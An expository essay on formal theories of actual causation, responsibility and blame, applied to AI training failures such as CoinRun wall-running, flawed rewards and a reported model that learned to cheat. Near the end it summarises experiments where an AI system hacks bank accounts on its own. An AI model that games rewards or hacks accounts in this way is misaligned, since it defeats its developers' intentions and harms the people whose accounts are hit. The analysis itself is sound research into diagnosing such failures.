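The definition is a test of whether X = x caused an outcome φ in a model M and a context u. X can be one variable or several, and x is its actual value. The context is the setting of the exogenous variables, and here it makes both children throw. (M, u) ⊨ φ means that φ is true when we solve the equations of M in context u. [X ← x′]φ means that φ is true after an intervention that sets X to x′, and ¬φ means that φ does not happen.

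All three versions share two conditions:

AC1: (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) and (M, u) ⊨ φ

AC3: X is minimal, so no smaller part of X satisfies AC1 and AC2

AC1 requires that the cause and the outcome both actually happened. AC3 removes irrelevant events from a cause. Halpern notes that without AC3, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

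The versions differ in AC2. In 2001, Halpern and Pearl divided the endogenous variables into two groups. Z contains X and the other variables on the route from X to the outcome, and W contains the variables off to the side. They required an alternative value x′ and a setting w of the variables in W such that:

AC2(a): (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ

AC2(b): (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W ← w, Z′ ← z\*] φ, for every subset Z′ of Z

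Here z\* stands for the actual values of the variables in Z′. AC2(a) is the but-for test under a contingency. AC2(b) limits which contingencies count by requiring that, if X keeps its actual value, the outcome still happens under the contingency, even when we also reset any of the variables on the route to their actual values.

Suzy's throw is a cause. Under the contingency that Billy does not throw, the bottle survives if she doesn't throw either, and it breaks if she does, whichever other variables we restore to their actual values. Billy's throw is not a cause. Under the contingency that Suzy does not throw, the bottle depends on his throw, which satisfies AC2(a). But AC2(b) fails, because the bottle survives his throw when we restore BH to its actual value of 0.

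The 2005 version kept AC2(a) and strengthened the other half:

AC2(bᵘ): (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W′ ← w, Z′ ← z\*] φ, for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z

The outcome must now also happen when we apply only part of the contingency. The 2015 version replaces both halves with a single condition:

AC2(aᵐ): (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w\*] ¬φ, for at least one alternative x′ and one choice of W

In this version, w\* must be the actual values of the variables in W, so we can hold those variables fixed but not change them. Suzy's throw meets the condition because the bottle survives if we hold BH at its actual value of 0 and remove her throw. Billy's throw does not, because Suzy's rock still hits the bottle without it, whichever other variables we hold at their actual values.

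Anything that passes the plain but-for test is a cause under all three versions, since W can be empty. So the verdicts on case 1, the CoinRun failure, don't change.

### Why only actual values

Each revision answered a case in which the definition counted too many things as causes. In an example by Mark Hopkins and Pearl, a prisoner dies if A loads a gun that B then fires, or if C loads and fires his own. A loads B's gun, but B does not fire it, and C shoots the prisoner. A's loading plays no part in the death, but it is a cause under the 2001 version.

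The equation for the learned policy, P = R or (D and B), has the same form as the one for the prisoner's death. Suppose that the reward is flawed (R = 1), the levels are one-sided (D = 1), and the learner prefers coins (B = 0). The agent learns to run to the wall because of the flawed reward, and the levels play no part. But if the reward were correct (R = 0) and the learner preferred going right (B = 1), wall-running would depend on the levels, so D = 1 is a cause under the 2001 version. The 2005 version also requires that the agent still run to the wall when D = 1 and only part of this contingency is applied. If we correct the reward but leave the learner's preference for coins, the agent goes for the coin even though the levels are one-sided, so D = 1 is not a cause.

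The 2005 version still allowed some strange contingencies. Suppose that A beats B in an election by 17 votes to 2. The two people who voted for B did not cause A's victory, and the definition does not count them as causes. But if we add a third candidate, C, who gets no votes, the definition counts B's voters as causes, because it allows a contingency in which eight of A's voters choose C instead. A then has 9 votes, B has 2 and C has 8, so if one of B's voters had also chosen C, A and C would have tied.

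Halpern bases the 2015 rule on how people defend the verdict about the bottle. They say that Suzy's rock hit it and Billy's did not, which are both facts about what happened. So a definition should use such facts and leave out what Billy or eight voters might have done. The rule also makes AC2(b) unnecessary, because freezing some variables at their actual values while leaving X alone changes nothing, so the outcome still happens. The resulting definition is also easier to compute.

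A drawback of the 2015 version is that a cause often consists of several events together. Halpern calls each event part of a cause, and he proves that any part of a cause under the 2015 version is a cause by itself under the 2001 and 2005 versions. The reverse is not true, as the example of B's two voters shows.

### Case 2: two sufficient causes

In case 2 the reward, the levels, the bias and the deployment situation are all 1, and the equations are P = R or (D and B) and F = P and T. Under the 2001 and 2005 versions, each of the three training ingredients is a cause:

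- For R = 1, the contingency is D = 0. With R = 0, P = 0 or (0 and 1) = 0, so F = 0. With R = 1, P = 1 and F = 1.
- For D = 1, the contingency is R = 0. With D = 0, P = 0 or (0 and 1) = 0, so F = 0. With D = 1, P = 0 or (1 and 1) = 1, so F = 1.
- For B = 1, the contingency is again R = 0. With B = 0, P = 0 or (1 and 0) = 0, so F = 0. With B = 1, P = 1 and F = 1.

AC2(b) and its stronger form both hold. Every variable on the route was actually 1, and setting any of them back to 1 cannot prevent the failure. Applying only part of the contingency cannot prevent it either, because each contingency changes just one variable.

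The 2015 version forbids these contingencies because they move the levels or the reward from their actual values. Changing the reward, the levels or the bias alone does not prevent the failure, as the but-for test showed, and freezing other variables at 1 does not help. Changing two at once gives:

| Changed to 0 | P | F | Is the pair a cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| R and D | 0 or (0 and 1) = 0 | 0 | yes |
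| R and B | 0 or (1 and 0) = 0 | 0 | yes |
| D and B | 1 or (0 and 0) = 1 | 1 | no |

So the causes are P and T, which pass the plain but-for test, and the sets {R, D} and {R, B}. R, D and B are each only part of a cause. Changing all three would also prevent the failure, but AC3 excludes {R, D, B} because changing a smaller set is enough.

The pairs are useful to a developer because changing both members of either pair repairs the system, though it may seem evasive to call each of two sufficient mistakes only part of a cause. The reward is in both pairs, so any repair that leaves the policy and the deployment alone has to correct the reward and change either the levels or the learner's bias.

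Halpern illustrates a further advantage of the 2015 version with a forest fire that involves lightning and an arsonist's match. If the forest needed both to burn, each is a cause under the 2015 version. If either was enough, only the two together are a cause. The older versions give the same list of causes in both situations. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models that Khalifa and colleagues trained, learned to cheat only when its training included both a flawed reward and an imitation stage that contained cheating, so each of those is a cause under the 2015 version. Under the older versions, an investigator who saw only the list of causes could not tell Qwen2.5-7B's failure from case 2.

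### Case 3: a cause and its backup

In case 3, where the model had nothing left to learn in the later phase, the equations are H = R, G = (D and B and not H), P = H or G, and F = P and T. The actual values are H = 1, G = 0, P = 1 and F = 1.

To test the reward under the 2015 version, freeze G at its actual value of 0 and set R to 0:

H = 0

P = 0 or 0 = 0

F = 0 and 1 = 0

The failure disappears, so R = 1 is a cause. We test the levels by setting D to 0. H depends only on the reward, so it is still 1, which gives P = 1 and F = 1. G was already 0, so freezing it changes nothing, and freezing H at 1 keeps the agent running to the wall. D = 1 is therefore not a cause, and for the same reason, neither is B = 1.

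The levels are not a cause or part of one. Any set of changes that prevents the failure must include R, H, P or T, and each of those is a cause by itself. AC3 requires a cause to be minimal, so it rules out any larger set that includes D.

The older versions of the definition give the same result. Under the contingency R = 0, wall-running depends on the levels, which satisfies AC2(a). But we may then restore G to its actual value, 0, and the agent no longer runs to the wall even with one-sided levels. The levels therefore fail the definition for the same reason that Billy's throw does.

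| | Case 2, 2001 and 2005 versions | Case 2, 2015 version | Case 3, all versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R (reward function) | cause | part of a cause | cause |
| D (training distribution) | cause | part of a cause | no |
| B (inductive bias) | cause | part of a cause | no |

So the flawed reward caused this failure, but correcting it alone would not have prevented the failure, because without the freeze the later phase would have caused it instead. Even when a report correctly names the reward as the cause, developers still need the same repairs as in case 2.

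This verdict depends on having H and G in the model. In *Pearl on Actual Causation*, a survey of the subject, Hitchcock (2021) sets two basic requirements for a causal model. It should give the variables their actual values, and it should imply only true statements about what would have happened otherwise. If we leave H and G out of case 3, the equation shrinks to P = R or (D and B), and the model still meets both requirements for the remaining variables. But D = 1 is now a cause under the 2001 and 2005 versions, by the same calculation as in case 2, and part of a cause under the 2015 version.

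The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. In case 2, we can add a variable G for "the levels taught wall-running and the reward did not", with the equation G = D and B and not R, and write P = R or G. Freezing G at 0 then makes the reward a cause and excludes the levels, although nothing about the training run has changed. Halpern makes this point with the forest fire and regards it as a feature, because the variables in a model reflect which details of the outcome we care about. I think that is too permissive for a training failure. G should stand for something that happened during the run, such as a later phase that left the agent's behaviour unchanged.

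### The NESS test

Legal scholars have their own answer to cases with more than one sufficient cause. Under the NESS test, an event is a cause if it is a *necessary element of a sufficient set*. That is, it belongs to a set of events that actually happened and were together enough for the outcome, and the set would not be enough without it. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré first described the test, and Richard Wright worked it out in detail.

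In case 2, R = 1 and T = 1 together are enough for the failure, and T = 1 alone is not, so the reward is a cause. D = 1, B = 1 and T = 1 together are also enough, and no two of the three are, so the levels and the bias are causes too. The NESS test agrees here with the 2001 and 2005 versions but not with the 2015 version, under which R, D and B are only parts of causes.

The NESS sets, such as {D, B, T}, correspond to the two routes to wall-running, and each contains events that were enough to produce the failure. The 2015 pairs, such as {R, D}, contain events whose removal would have closed both routes and prevented the failure.

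The word "sufficient" is a problem in case 3. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, discusses Wright's example in which Paula poisons Victoria's tea, Victoria drinks it, and Sharon shoots her dead before the poison works. Drinking the poisoned tea seems sufficient for Victoria's death, so the simple test counts the poisoning as a cause. Similarly, D, B and T seem sufficient for the failure in case 3, which would make the backup levels a cause.

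Halpern's remedy is to require *strong sufficiency*. A set is strongly sufficient if it still guarantees the outcome when we add any other events that really happened. In Wright's story, one such event is that Victoria did not die at the moment when the poison would have killed her, because she was already dead. Once we fix that fact, the poisoning no longer guarantees her death. In case 3, the fact to add is G = 0, meaning that the later phase taught nothing. D, B and T then do not guarantee the failure, but R and T still do, so the reward is a cause and the levels are not.

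Halpern points out that this version is also flawed, because the set has to guarantee the outcome in every possible context. If bad weather could cancel an election, no set of votes guarantees a win, so no vote is a cause of a win, even in fine weather. A training run that a hardware fault could interrupt would have the same problem, because no choice of reward or levels would guarantee what the agent learns. Halpern solves this by considering only a limited set of contexts.

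In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers looks for a definition of causation that an AI system could use to judge its own responsibility. He builds the NESS test from steps of direct causation. A set of events is sufficient for an outcome if its events guarantee the outcome whatever values all the other variables take. An event directly causes an outcome if it is a necessary element of such a set. In case 2, R = 1 directly causes P = 1, and P = 1, together with T = 1, directly causes F = 1, so the reward causes the failure through this chain. D = 1 and B = 1 also cause P = 1, because together they guarantee it whatever the reward is.

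Beckers prefers a counterfactual version, which also requires the candidate to have an alternative value that would not itself have caused the outcome by the same route. In case 2, R = 1, D = 1 and B = 1 all remain causes, because none of the alternatives (a correct reward, varied levels or a learner that prefers coins) helps to teach wall-running.

The extra condition matters when the alternative is just as bad. Suppose the developers can train on an old set of levels or a new one, and each is one-sided enough to teach wall-running by itself. They choose the new set. Under the plain NESS test, their choice is a cause, because the choice and the fact that the new set was one-sided were together enough for the agent to run to the wall. Under the counterfactual version it is not, because the agent would also have run to the wall if they had chosen the old set. Under the 2015 version, the choice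 is part of a cause, together with the fact that the old set was one-sided too, because changing both would have prevented the failure.

In case 2, then, the disagreement with the 2015 version is mostly about whether part of a cause should itself be called a cause. Beckers himself accepts that one can count every member of a Halpern-Pearl cause as a cause, and if we do, all the definitions agree about R, D and B.

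### The gang leader and his henchman

Ian Rosenberg and Clark Glymour have a more serious complaint. Rosenberg and Glymour, in *Actual Causality*, a review of Halpern's 2016 book of that name, describe a gang leader who orders an obedient henchman to join him in a murder. Both shoot at the same moment, and either shot would have killed the victim. With GS for the leader's shot, HS for the henchman's and ED for the death:

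HS = GS

ED = GS or HS

If the leader doesn't shoot, neither does the henchman, and the victim lives. The leader is therefore a but-for cause. If the henchman alone doesn't shoot, the leader still kills the victim, and freezing the leader's shot at its actual value does not change that. Under the 2015 version, the henchman is neither a cause nor part of one. Rosenberg and Glymour call this "a morally intolerable result". Even if the henchman obeys only some of the time, the probability that he is a cause is still zero.

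The same structure can occur in training. Suppose that one team writes a reward function that gives reward for reaching the wall, and because of this a second team puts the coin at the wall in every level, so D = R. Correcting the reward would have changed the levels as well and prevented the failure. Varying only the levels would not have prevented it, because the flawed reward would have remained. The reward is therefore a cause of the failure and the levels are not, although the levels would have caused the failure by themselves.

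Part of the reply is in the review, where Rosenberg and Glymour agree that the verdict is right for machines. If one component is stuck and makes another go wrong, engineers call the first the root cause, and replacing it fixes the machine. The same is true of the two teams, since correcting the reward also fixes the levels. Halpern also accepts the verdict.

The definition is also more flexible about blame than the review allows. The older versions count the henchman as a cause, since the victim's death depends on him under the contingency that the leader does not shoot. The 2015 version can also do so if the model records how the victim died. Such a model has one variable for a death from the leader's bullet alone, one for a death from the henchman's alone and one for a death from both, and the victim dies if any of them is 1. Only the third is 1 in the actual case. If we hold "leader's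 bullet alone" at 0 and remove the henchman's shot, all three variables are 0 and the victim lives, so the henchman is a cause. Halpern adds variables in the same way to make the match and the lightning each a cause rather than part of one.

I think this reply works for the murder but creates another problem. A court has a reason to care whose bullets killed the victim, so the extra variables belong in its model. But anyone who dislikes a verdict can now look for variables that change it, and the definition does not specify which ones are legitimate. Rosenberg and Glymour also argue that Halpern's attempts to repair his theory by ranking some situations as more normal than others make it give the wrong verdict on the bottle. They conclude that no coherent and adequate theory has emerged.

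Hitchcock agrees that no definition captures every judgement people make, but this troubles him less. He sees actual causation as a specialised concept built on a more basic causal structure. Even without a definition, we can use the equations to work out what would happen if someone corrected the reward or varied the levels. People may therefore agree on how to fix the agent while still disputing the second team's share of the blame.

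### Where overdetermination ends and preemption begins

Sjur Dyrkolbotn's objection, in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017), concerns the boundary between case 2 and case 3. In his example, Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison, Julie gives him a whole one, and Bob dies. Dyrkolbotn holds that Jane contributed to the death. Under the 2015 version, only Julie is a cause, because removing her dose would have saved Bob and removing Jane's would not. AC3 then excludes any larger set that contains Julie. The plain NESS test also leaves Jane out, while the 2001 and 2005 versions of Halpern and Pearl's definition include her.

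Whether Jane is part of a cause also depends on things that seem irrelevant to what she did. Suppose Julie's only options were a whole dose and half a dose. Reducing her dose to half would not have saved Bob, since Jane's half would have made up the rest. Only changing both doses would have saved him, so Jane is now part of a cause. She also becomes part of a cause if we replace Julie with two poisoners who each give 99 per cent of a lethal dose, although her share of the total is then smaller.

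Dyrkolbotn thinks that the theory treats Jane as if Julie had preempted her, when nothing stopped Jane's poison from working. He proposes that we treat a candidate as a cause unless some variable that is not itself a cause shows that something blocked it. In the bottle story, BH = 0 shows that Billy's throw was blocked, and in case 3, G = 0 shows the same for the levels. Case 2 has no such variable, so the levels should count as causes there, and the 2015 version does at least make them part of a cause.

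The principle and the 2015 version therefore agree on both training cases. They disagree when causes vary in strength. Suppose that the flawed reward pushes the agent towards the wall with strength 1, the one-sided levels push with strength 0.5, and the agent learns to run there if the total reaches 1. The levels are in the same position as Jane. Under the 2015 version, they are not part of any cause of the failure unless the only alternative reward would have pushed with strength 0.5.

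Halpern discusses almost the same example. Company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and 80 are enough to kill the fish. Under his 2015 definition only A is a cause, though the law would typically count B as a contributing cause. He does not think the right answer is clear, and suggests handling such cases with degrees of responsibility and blame, which can assign B a share even if it is not a cause.

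A stronger reply to the complaint about Julie's options is that Dyrkolbotn's own principle depends on them too. Suppose Julie could only have given a whole dose or nothing. With a whole dose, Bob dies whatever Jane does, and with nothing, he survives her half. Jane's poison never makes a difference, so she isn't a candidate under Dyrkolbotn's principle, although she did exactly what she did before. This dependence isn't specific to the 2015 version, because any theory that identifies causes by what would have happened otherwise has to specify which alternatives are open. Dyrkolbotn's complaint about AC3 is harder to answer, because the condition Halpern uses to remove irrelevant events such as the sneeze also removes Jane's poison.

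Dyrkolbotn also objects to how the 2015 version reaches the right answer about the bottle. That version requires us to imagine that Suzy does not throw, Billy does, and his rock still misses, which the equations rule out because Billy never misses an intact bottle. In case 3, the matching state has a corrected reward, one-sided levels, a learner that prefers going right, and a later phase in which it learns nothing. The equations rule that out too, but a developer can produce it by correcting the reward and stopping the run after the opening phase. The result is evidence about what caused the original failure only if the learner also learned nothing in the later phase of the original run. Otherwise, stopping early would also remove part of what caused the failure.

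## Degrees of responsibility and blame

Halpern and Pearl's definition sorts events into causes and non-causes, which is sometimes too coarse. Suppose Mr B beats Mr G in an election by 6 votes to 5. Each of his six voters is a cause of the victory. If he wins 11–0, the 2001 version of the definition counts each of his eleven voters as a cause too, although none of them could have changed the result alone. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a number between 0 and 1 to separate such cases, the *degree of responsibility*. It is 0 for anything that is not a cause. For a cause it is

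1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other variables that we must move off their actual values before the outcome depends on the candidate. In the 6–5 vote, k is 0 and each of the winner's voters gets 1. In the 11–0 vote, five others must switch sides before one more switch would cost Mr B the election, so each voter gets 1/6. At 1001–0 each gets 1/501.

An event's degree of responsibility measures how close it came to making the difference, and Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. They first used the measure to check computer programs. If a program has to reach a certain state at least once and reaches it three times, each visit gets 1/3, and the program could lose any two visits and still meet the requirement. Engineers want this redundancy in a program, but redundant causes of a training failure are a problem because the failure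 persists when developers correct only one mistake.

### Grading the three cases

In case 1, the CoinRun failure, D and B are but-for causes, so k is 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. The reward is not a cause, so R has a degree of 0.

In case 2, the contingency that makes R, D or B a cause always changes one other variable, so k is 1 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. The policy P and the deployment situation T are but-for causes in every case, so their degree of responsibility is always 1.

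The 2004 measure needs a new form for the 2015 definition. As *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (2014) points out, Chockler and Halpern assumed that a cause is always a single event, and under the 2015 version it can be a set of them. That version also never moves the other variables, so k would have nothing to count. Halpern's 2016 book adapts the measure. If X is the set of variables in the cause and W is the set that we freeze at their actual values, each event in the cause gets

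1 / (|X| + |W|)

for the smallest such total. In the 11–0 vote, a cause is a set of six voters and nobody else needs freezing, which again gives 1/6. In case 2 the causes {R, D} and {R, B} have two members each, so R, D and B keep their 1/2.

The two counts disagree on case 3, the preemption case. The reward is a cause there once we freeze G, the variable for what the later phase taught, at 0. Since 0 is G's actual value, we have changed nothing, so k is 0 and the 2004 count gives the reward a degree of responsibility of 1. The later count includes frozen variables. With one variable in the cause and one in W, it gives the reward 1/2. Both counts give the levels and the bias 0.

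| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3, 2004 count | Case 3, later count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R (reward function) | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| D (training distribution) | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| B (inductive bias) | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

Chockler and Halpern found the same problem in the Suzy and Billy example. Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1/2 in the simple model with three variables, but 1 in the model that records whose rock hit, because there we can hold Billy's rock fixed as a miss. They suggest that one might rule out a state in which Billy throws at an intact bottle and misses. We then have to suppose that Billy doesn't throw, and Suzy's degree returns to 1/2. Ruling out the matching state in case 3 also lowers the reward's degree to 1/2. So does the wording in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016), which takes k to be the size of W, whether or not any variable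 in W changes value.

The later count suits developers better. Under the 2004 count, the reward in case 3 has the same grade as the levels in case 1, so anyone who takes a 1 to mean that fixing the cause removes the failure would be right about the levels but wrong about the reward. The drawback of the later count is that the reward gets 1/2 in both case 2 and case 3, so only the grades of D and B distinguish those cases.

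### Splitting the data

Suppose that the training levels in case 2 come in two sets, D1 and D2, and that either is one-sided enough to teach wall-running:

P = R or ((D1 or D2) and B)

All the variables are 1. D1 now makes a difference only if we correct the reward and also change D2, so k is 2 and D1 and D2 each get 1/3. R stays at 1/2 because a single change, to the learner's bias, blocks the other route. B stays at 1/2 because it makes a difference once we correct the reward. The later count gives the same numbers, using the causes {R, D1, D2} and {R, B}.

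Only the list of the training run's parts has changed. If there are n sets and each is enough to teach the agent the habit, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/(n + 1). A developer who sorted the levels into a hundred such folders would get 1/101 for each folder. If the agent had needed both sets to learn the habit, each set's degree would have stayed at 1/2. The reward's degree also depends on the list. If the investigator treats the learner's bias as fixed background and leaves it out, the reward matters only when both sets are varied, and the degree of R falls to 1/3.

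The grades are also not shares of a total. R, D and B add up to 3/2 before the split, and the four parts add up to 5/3 after it. The total for the data alone rises from 1/2 to 2/3, even though each piece has a lower grade than the undivided data had.

Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, calls the degree of responsibility naive and says it "does not act like probability at all". In his example, voter 1 controls 8 votes, voter 2 controls 3, and both back Mr B, who wins. If each must cast all his votes for one candidate, only voter 1 is a cause of the win, with degree 1. If voters may split their blocks, voter 2 becomes a cause with degree 1/2, since his votes would decide the election if voter 1 split 4–4. Voter 2 would still get 1/2 if he had one vote and voter 1 had a thousand.

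One remedy is to give the variables weights. Chockler and Halpern suggest dividing the candidate's weight by its weight plus the weight of whatever else must change. If the reward and the bias each weigh 1 and each half of the data weighs 1/2, each half gets 0.5/(0.5 + 1.5) = 1/4. Together the halves get 1/2, the same as the undivided data. The weights fix the arithmetic in this example, but somebody has to choose them, and it is hard to see how many levels should weigh as much as one reward function.

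Weights also make no difference for events that are already critical. In Chockler and Halpern's example, two people dump 900 and 100 pounds of garbage on a porch that can bear 999. The porch would have held either load alone, so by their definition each person's degree of responsibility is 1, not the 1/2 they give. They suggest weights as a way to assign more to the first person, but the weighted formula also gives 1 to both, because nothing else has to change for either load to be critical.

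### Blame and what the designer knew

The degree of responsibility takes the facts as known. *Blame*, in Chockler and Halpern's sense, depends on what the person who acted believed beforehand. It is the expected degree of responsibility:

blame = the sum, over all situations she thought possible, of (probability of the situation) × (degree of responsibility in it)

Chockler and Halpern give the example of a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has a live bullet. None of them knows which one has it. All ten shoot and the prisoner dies. The marksman with the live bullet has degree of responsibility 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has degree of blame 1/10.

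Now take a designer who has a correct reward and keeps levels in which the coin is always at the wall. She knows that players will meet coins elsewhere. She thinks there is a probability of 0.3 that the learner prefers going right (B = 1). If it does, her levels have degree of responsibility 1 for the failure, and if it doesn't, there is no failure. Her blame for keeping the levels is

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3

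The agent then runs to the wall, which shows that B was 1. The levels' responsibility is 1, but her blame is still 0.3 because blame depends on what she believed when she chose the levels.

Perhaps the designer should have believed something else. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's blame is 0 relative to what he knew. A lawyer would argue that the danger was well documented and that he should have checked, and his blame is high relative to what he would then have known. The same argument applies to the designer. Langosco and colleagues got wall-running from every random seed they reported, so anyone who built a similar game after reading them should have put the probability much nearer to 1 than to 0.3.

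A third possibility is to assess blame by what people know after the event. In an example Chockler and Halpern take from Glenn Shafer, a farmer sprays insecticide, which raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20 to 30 per cent, and the neighbour catches one. Of every three colds that occur with spraying, two would have occurred anyway, so the farmer's blame is 1/3. An investigator could reason the same way about a data set that raised the rate of some failure from 20 to 30 per cent, provided the data didn't also prevent some failures.

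Blame inherits the quarrels between versions of the definition. Suppose a colleague of the designer has written a reward that pays for reaching the wall, and she knows it, and she keeps the one-sided levels anyway. If B is 1, her levels have degree 1/2. If B is 0, the reward alone teaches the agent to run to the wall and the levels do nothing. The 2015 version gives them 0 there, and her blame is 0.3 × 1/2 = 0.15. But the 2004 measure rests on the 2001 version, which counts even these idle levels as a cause, because they would have mattered with a correct reward and a different learner. That takes two changes, so they get 1/3, and her blame becomes

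0.3 × 1/2 + 0.7 × 1/3 ≈ 0.38

The extra 0.23 comes entirely from situations in which her levels taught the agent nothing.

Under the 2015 version, the colleague's mistake cuts her blame from 0.3 to 0.15, although it made the failure more likely. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that American injury law often does not reduce one defendant's responsibility because another also did wrong, and that a victim may recover the full damages from whichever of them can pay. Beckers gives a related reason not to base decisions on such numbers. He argues that an agent should first minimise the probability of the bad outcome, and only then the probability of being a cause of it. A designer who cared only about lowering her own degree of blame would have no reason to tell her colleague about the reward.

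Other measures also account for how good or bad a person thinks the possible outcomes are. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines blameworthiness relative to both these judgments and the person's beliefs.

### How far the rewards would have to change

Chockler and Halpern count how many other things must change before the outcome depends on the reward. In his 2022 post *Outer vs inner misalignment*, Richard Ngo instead proposes asking how much the training rewards themselves would have had to change to prevent the misbehaviour. Rewards and inductive biases both contribute to everything a policy does, so he uses this test to separate outer failures, caused mainly by incorrect rewards, from inner failures, caused mainly by inductive biases. If correcting a few training examples would have prevented the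 misbehaviour, the failure is clearly outer. If strong biases would have caused it despite almost any change in the rewards, the failure is inner.

Unlike the small model, Ngo's measure distinguishes a reward that is wrong on ten examples from one that is wrong on ten million. In the small model the reward is either right or wrong, so both have R = 1.

Ngo's measure fails when causes are redundant, however, because it is a quantitative but-for test and overlooks the same causes as any but-for test. In case 2, the agent would still run to the wall if the reward were completely corrected, so the failure counts as inner even though the flawed reward was enough to cause it. The degree of responsibility at least assigns the reward a value of 1/2.

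How to classify Case 1 depends on what counts as changing the rewards. If the levels stay as they are, no change helps, because the coin and the wall are in the same place and rewarding the agent for reaching one also rewards it for reaching the other. The failure is then inner. But if developers may also change the levels in which the agent earns rewards, a small correction helps a lot, as Langosco and colleagues found when they varied the coin's position in 2 per cent of levels. Ngo's two categories have no separate place for the training distribution, which is where the mistake was in CoinRun.

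Ngo notes that the boundary between outer and inner failures can shift. Rewards today depend on behaviour, but if researchers learned to base them on a network's internal activity too, more failures would count as outer, since better rewards could have prevented them. He considers this a merit, because a failure that developers can trace to the rewards is easier to fix.

### Agents that act in sequence

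Designers and trained agents usually make many decisions in sequence. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) studies groups of agents who act step by step, each with partial information. It starts from the later form of the measure, in which an agent's degree of responsibility is the number of its own actions in a cause, divided by the sum of the cause's size and the number of actions held fixed. The agent gets the highest value that any cause allows.

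They show how an agent can lower its own degree of responsibility. An assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and takes the first. If he had no further plans, his degree of responsibility is 1. If he would have used the second chance had he skipped the first, we must freeze his second decision to see the effect of the first, and his degree falls to 1/2. The flawed reward gets 1/2 in case 3 for the same reason, and if the same developers also chose the one-sided levels, their second mistake lowers the degree of their first. Triantafyllou and colleagues avoid this by leaving an agent's own frozen actions out of the count, which gives the assassin 1 either way. They also average over all the causes in which an agent took part, whereas the original measure uses only the most favourable one.

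To see how much such choices matter, they simulated a card game in which two agents bid together against two opponents, and worked out which of the agents' plays had kept them from winning. In one five-card game that ended in a 0–0 draw, they found 19 combinations of a cause and the actions held fixed or changed alongside it. As they included more of this information in their formulas, most of the responsibility moved from one agent to the other.

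They also think that the 2015 definition misclassifies some actions, because an action should belong to a cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the imagined alternative. Correcting for this and for unnecessary frozen actions changed the agents' grades in a sampled game by a total of at most 50 to 112 per cent, depending on the formula. Removing the unnecessary actions changed the original measure's grades in only 1 of 250 games, but the correction for information affected that measure more than any other. The simulation assumed that the investigator knew every agent's policy and every chance event and could search all the alternatives, which the auditor of a real multi-agent system can't do.

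Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) argue in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* that methods based on actual causation put too much blame on whoever contributes most to a task, and that they use real-world probabilities where they should use the standard of knowledge that a responsible AI system ought to meet. Neither objection fits Chockler and Halpern very well. Their measure of responsibility often ignores the size of a contribution, as the example of the voter with one vote shows, and their definition of blame already allows for what someone should have known.

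Qi and colleagues propose an alternative that compares an action with a reference action. The action's blameworthiness is the amount by which it raises the probability of the bad outcome, or 0 if it doesn't raise it, and they discount this if the action saves costs. In case 2 this would excuse everybody, as the but-for test does, because neither mistake raises the probability of failure when the other is present.

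For single outcomes, Qi and colleagues consider a system in which an AI model decides when it is confident and passes the case to a human when it isn't. They hold the model and the designer of the hand-over rule responsible if a human alone would have avoided the mistake. They also hold both responsible if the human would have made the same mistake and the model never asked, although asking would have changed nothing. No measure based on actual causes can give that result. They reach it because they think a model should always consider asking for help.

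### How people judge

There is some evidence that people's judgements of responsibility follow Chockler and Halpern's 2004 measure. Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado had groups play a game in which each player counted triangles, then asked participants how responsible each player was for the result. According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research on how people explain things, the measure predicted the ratings better than either a simple but-for model or a model based on how far each player's count was from the correct number.

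Later work by the same researchers with Ro'i Zultan suggests, as Halpern reports it, that people consider both how many changes would make an event critical and how many different ways there are to make it critical. In case 2, the reward (R), the levels (D) and the bias (B) all have degree of responsibility 1/2. But the reward becomes critical if we either vary the levels or change the bias, while the levels and the bias become critical only if we correct the reward. If people judge training failures as they judge games, they should hold the reward more responsible than the levels.

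Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five experiments in which people in Britain and the United States read a story about a hacked bank account and rated each party's causal role and blame on separate scales from 0 to 100. In the basic story, a user tells an AI system to make money and the system decides by itself to hack accounts. The system got 80 for cause and the user 42. When the user ordered the hacking, the user got 82 and the system 62. It made little difference whether the system had also thought up the goal of getting money.

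People judged humans more harshly than AI systems for the same conduct. When the AI system gave the order to hack and a human carried it out, the human was rated about 83 and the system 57. An AI system that carried out such an order was rated 62.

The fourth experiment added the developer, who had either found in testing that the system could attack banks and released it anyway, or never run the tests. Participants rated the developer as highly causal in both versions, with no significant difference between them. This is more consistent with blame that depends on what someone should have known than with blame that depends on what they did know, although the two versions also differed in what the user asked for. Including the developer lowered ratings of the user, especially when the user had only asked for money, but had little effect on ratings of the AI system.

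In the last experiment, Carro and Lagnado split the AI system into a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. The tool's causal rating was 78 and the language model's was 69. The rating for the user who had only asked for money fell from 51 to 25, although the user did the same thing as before.

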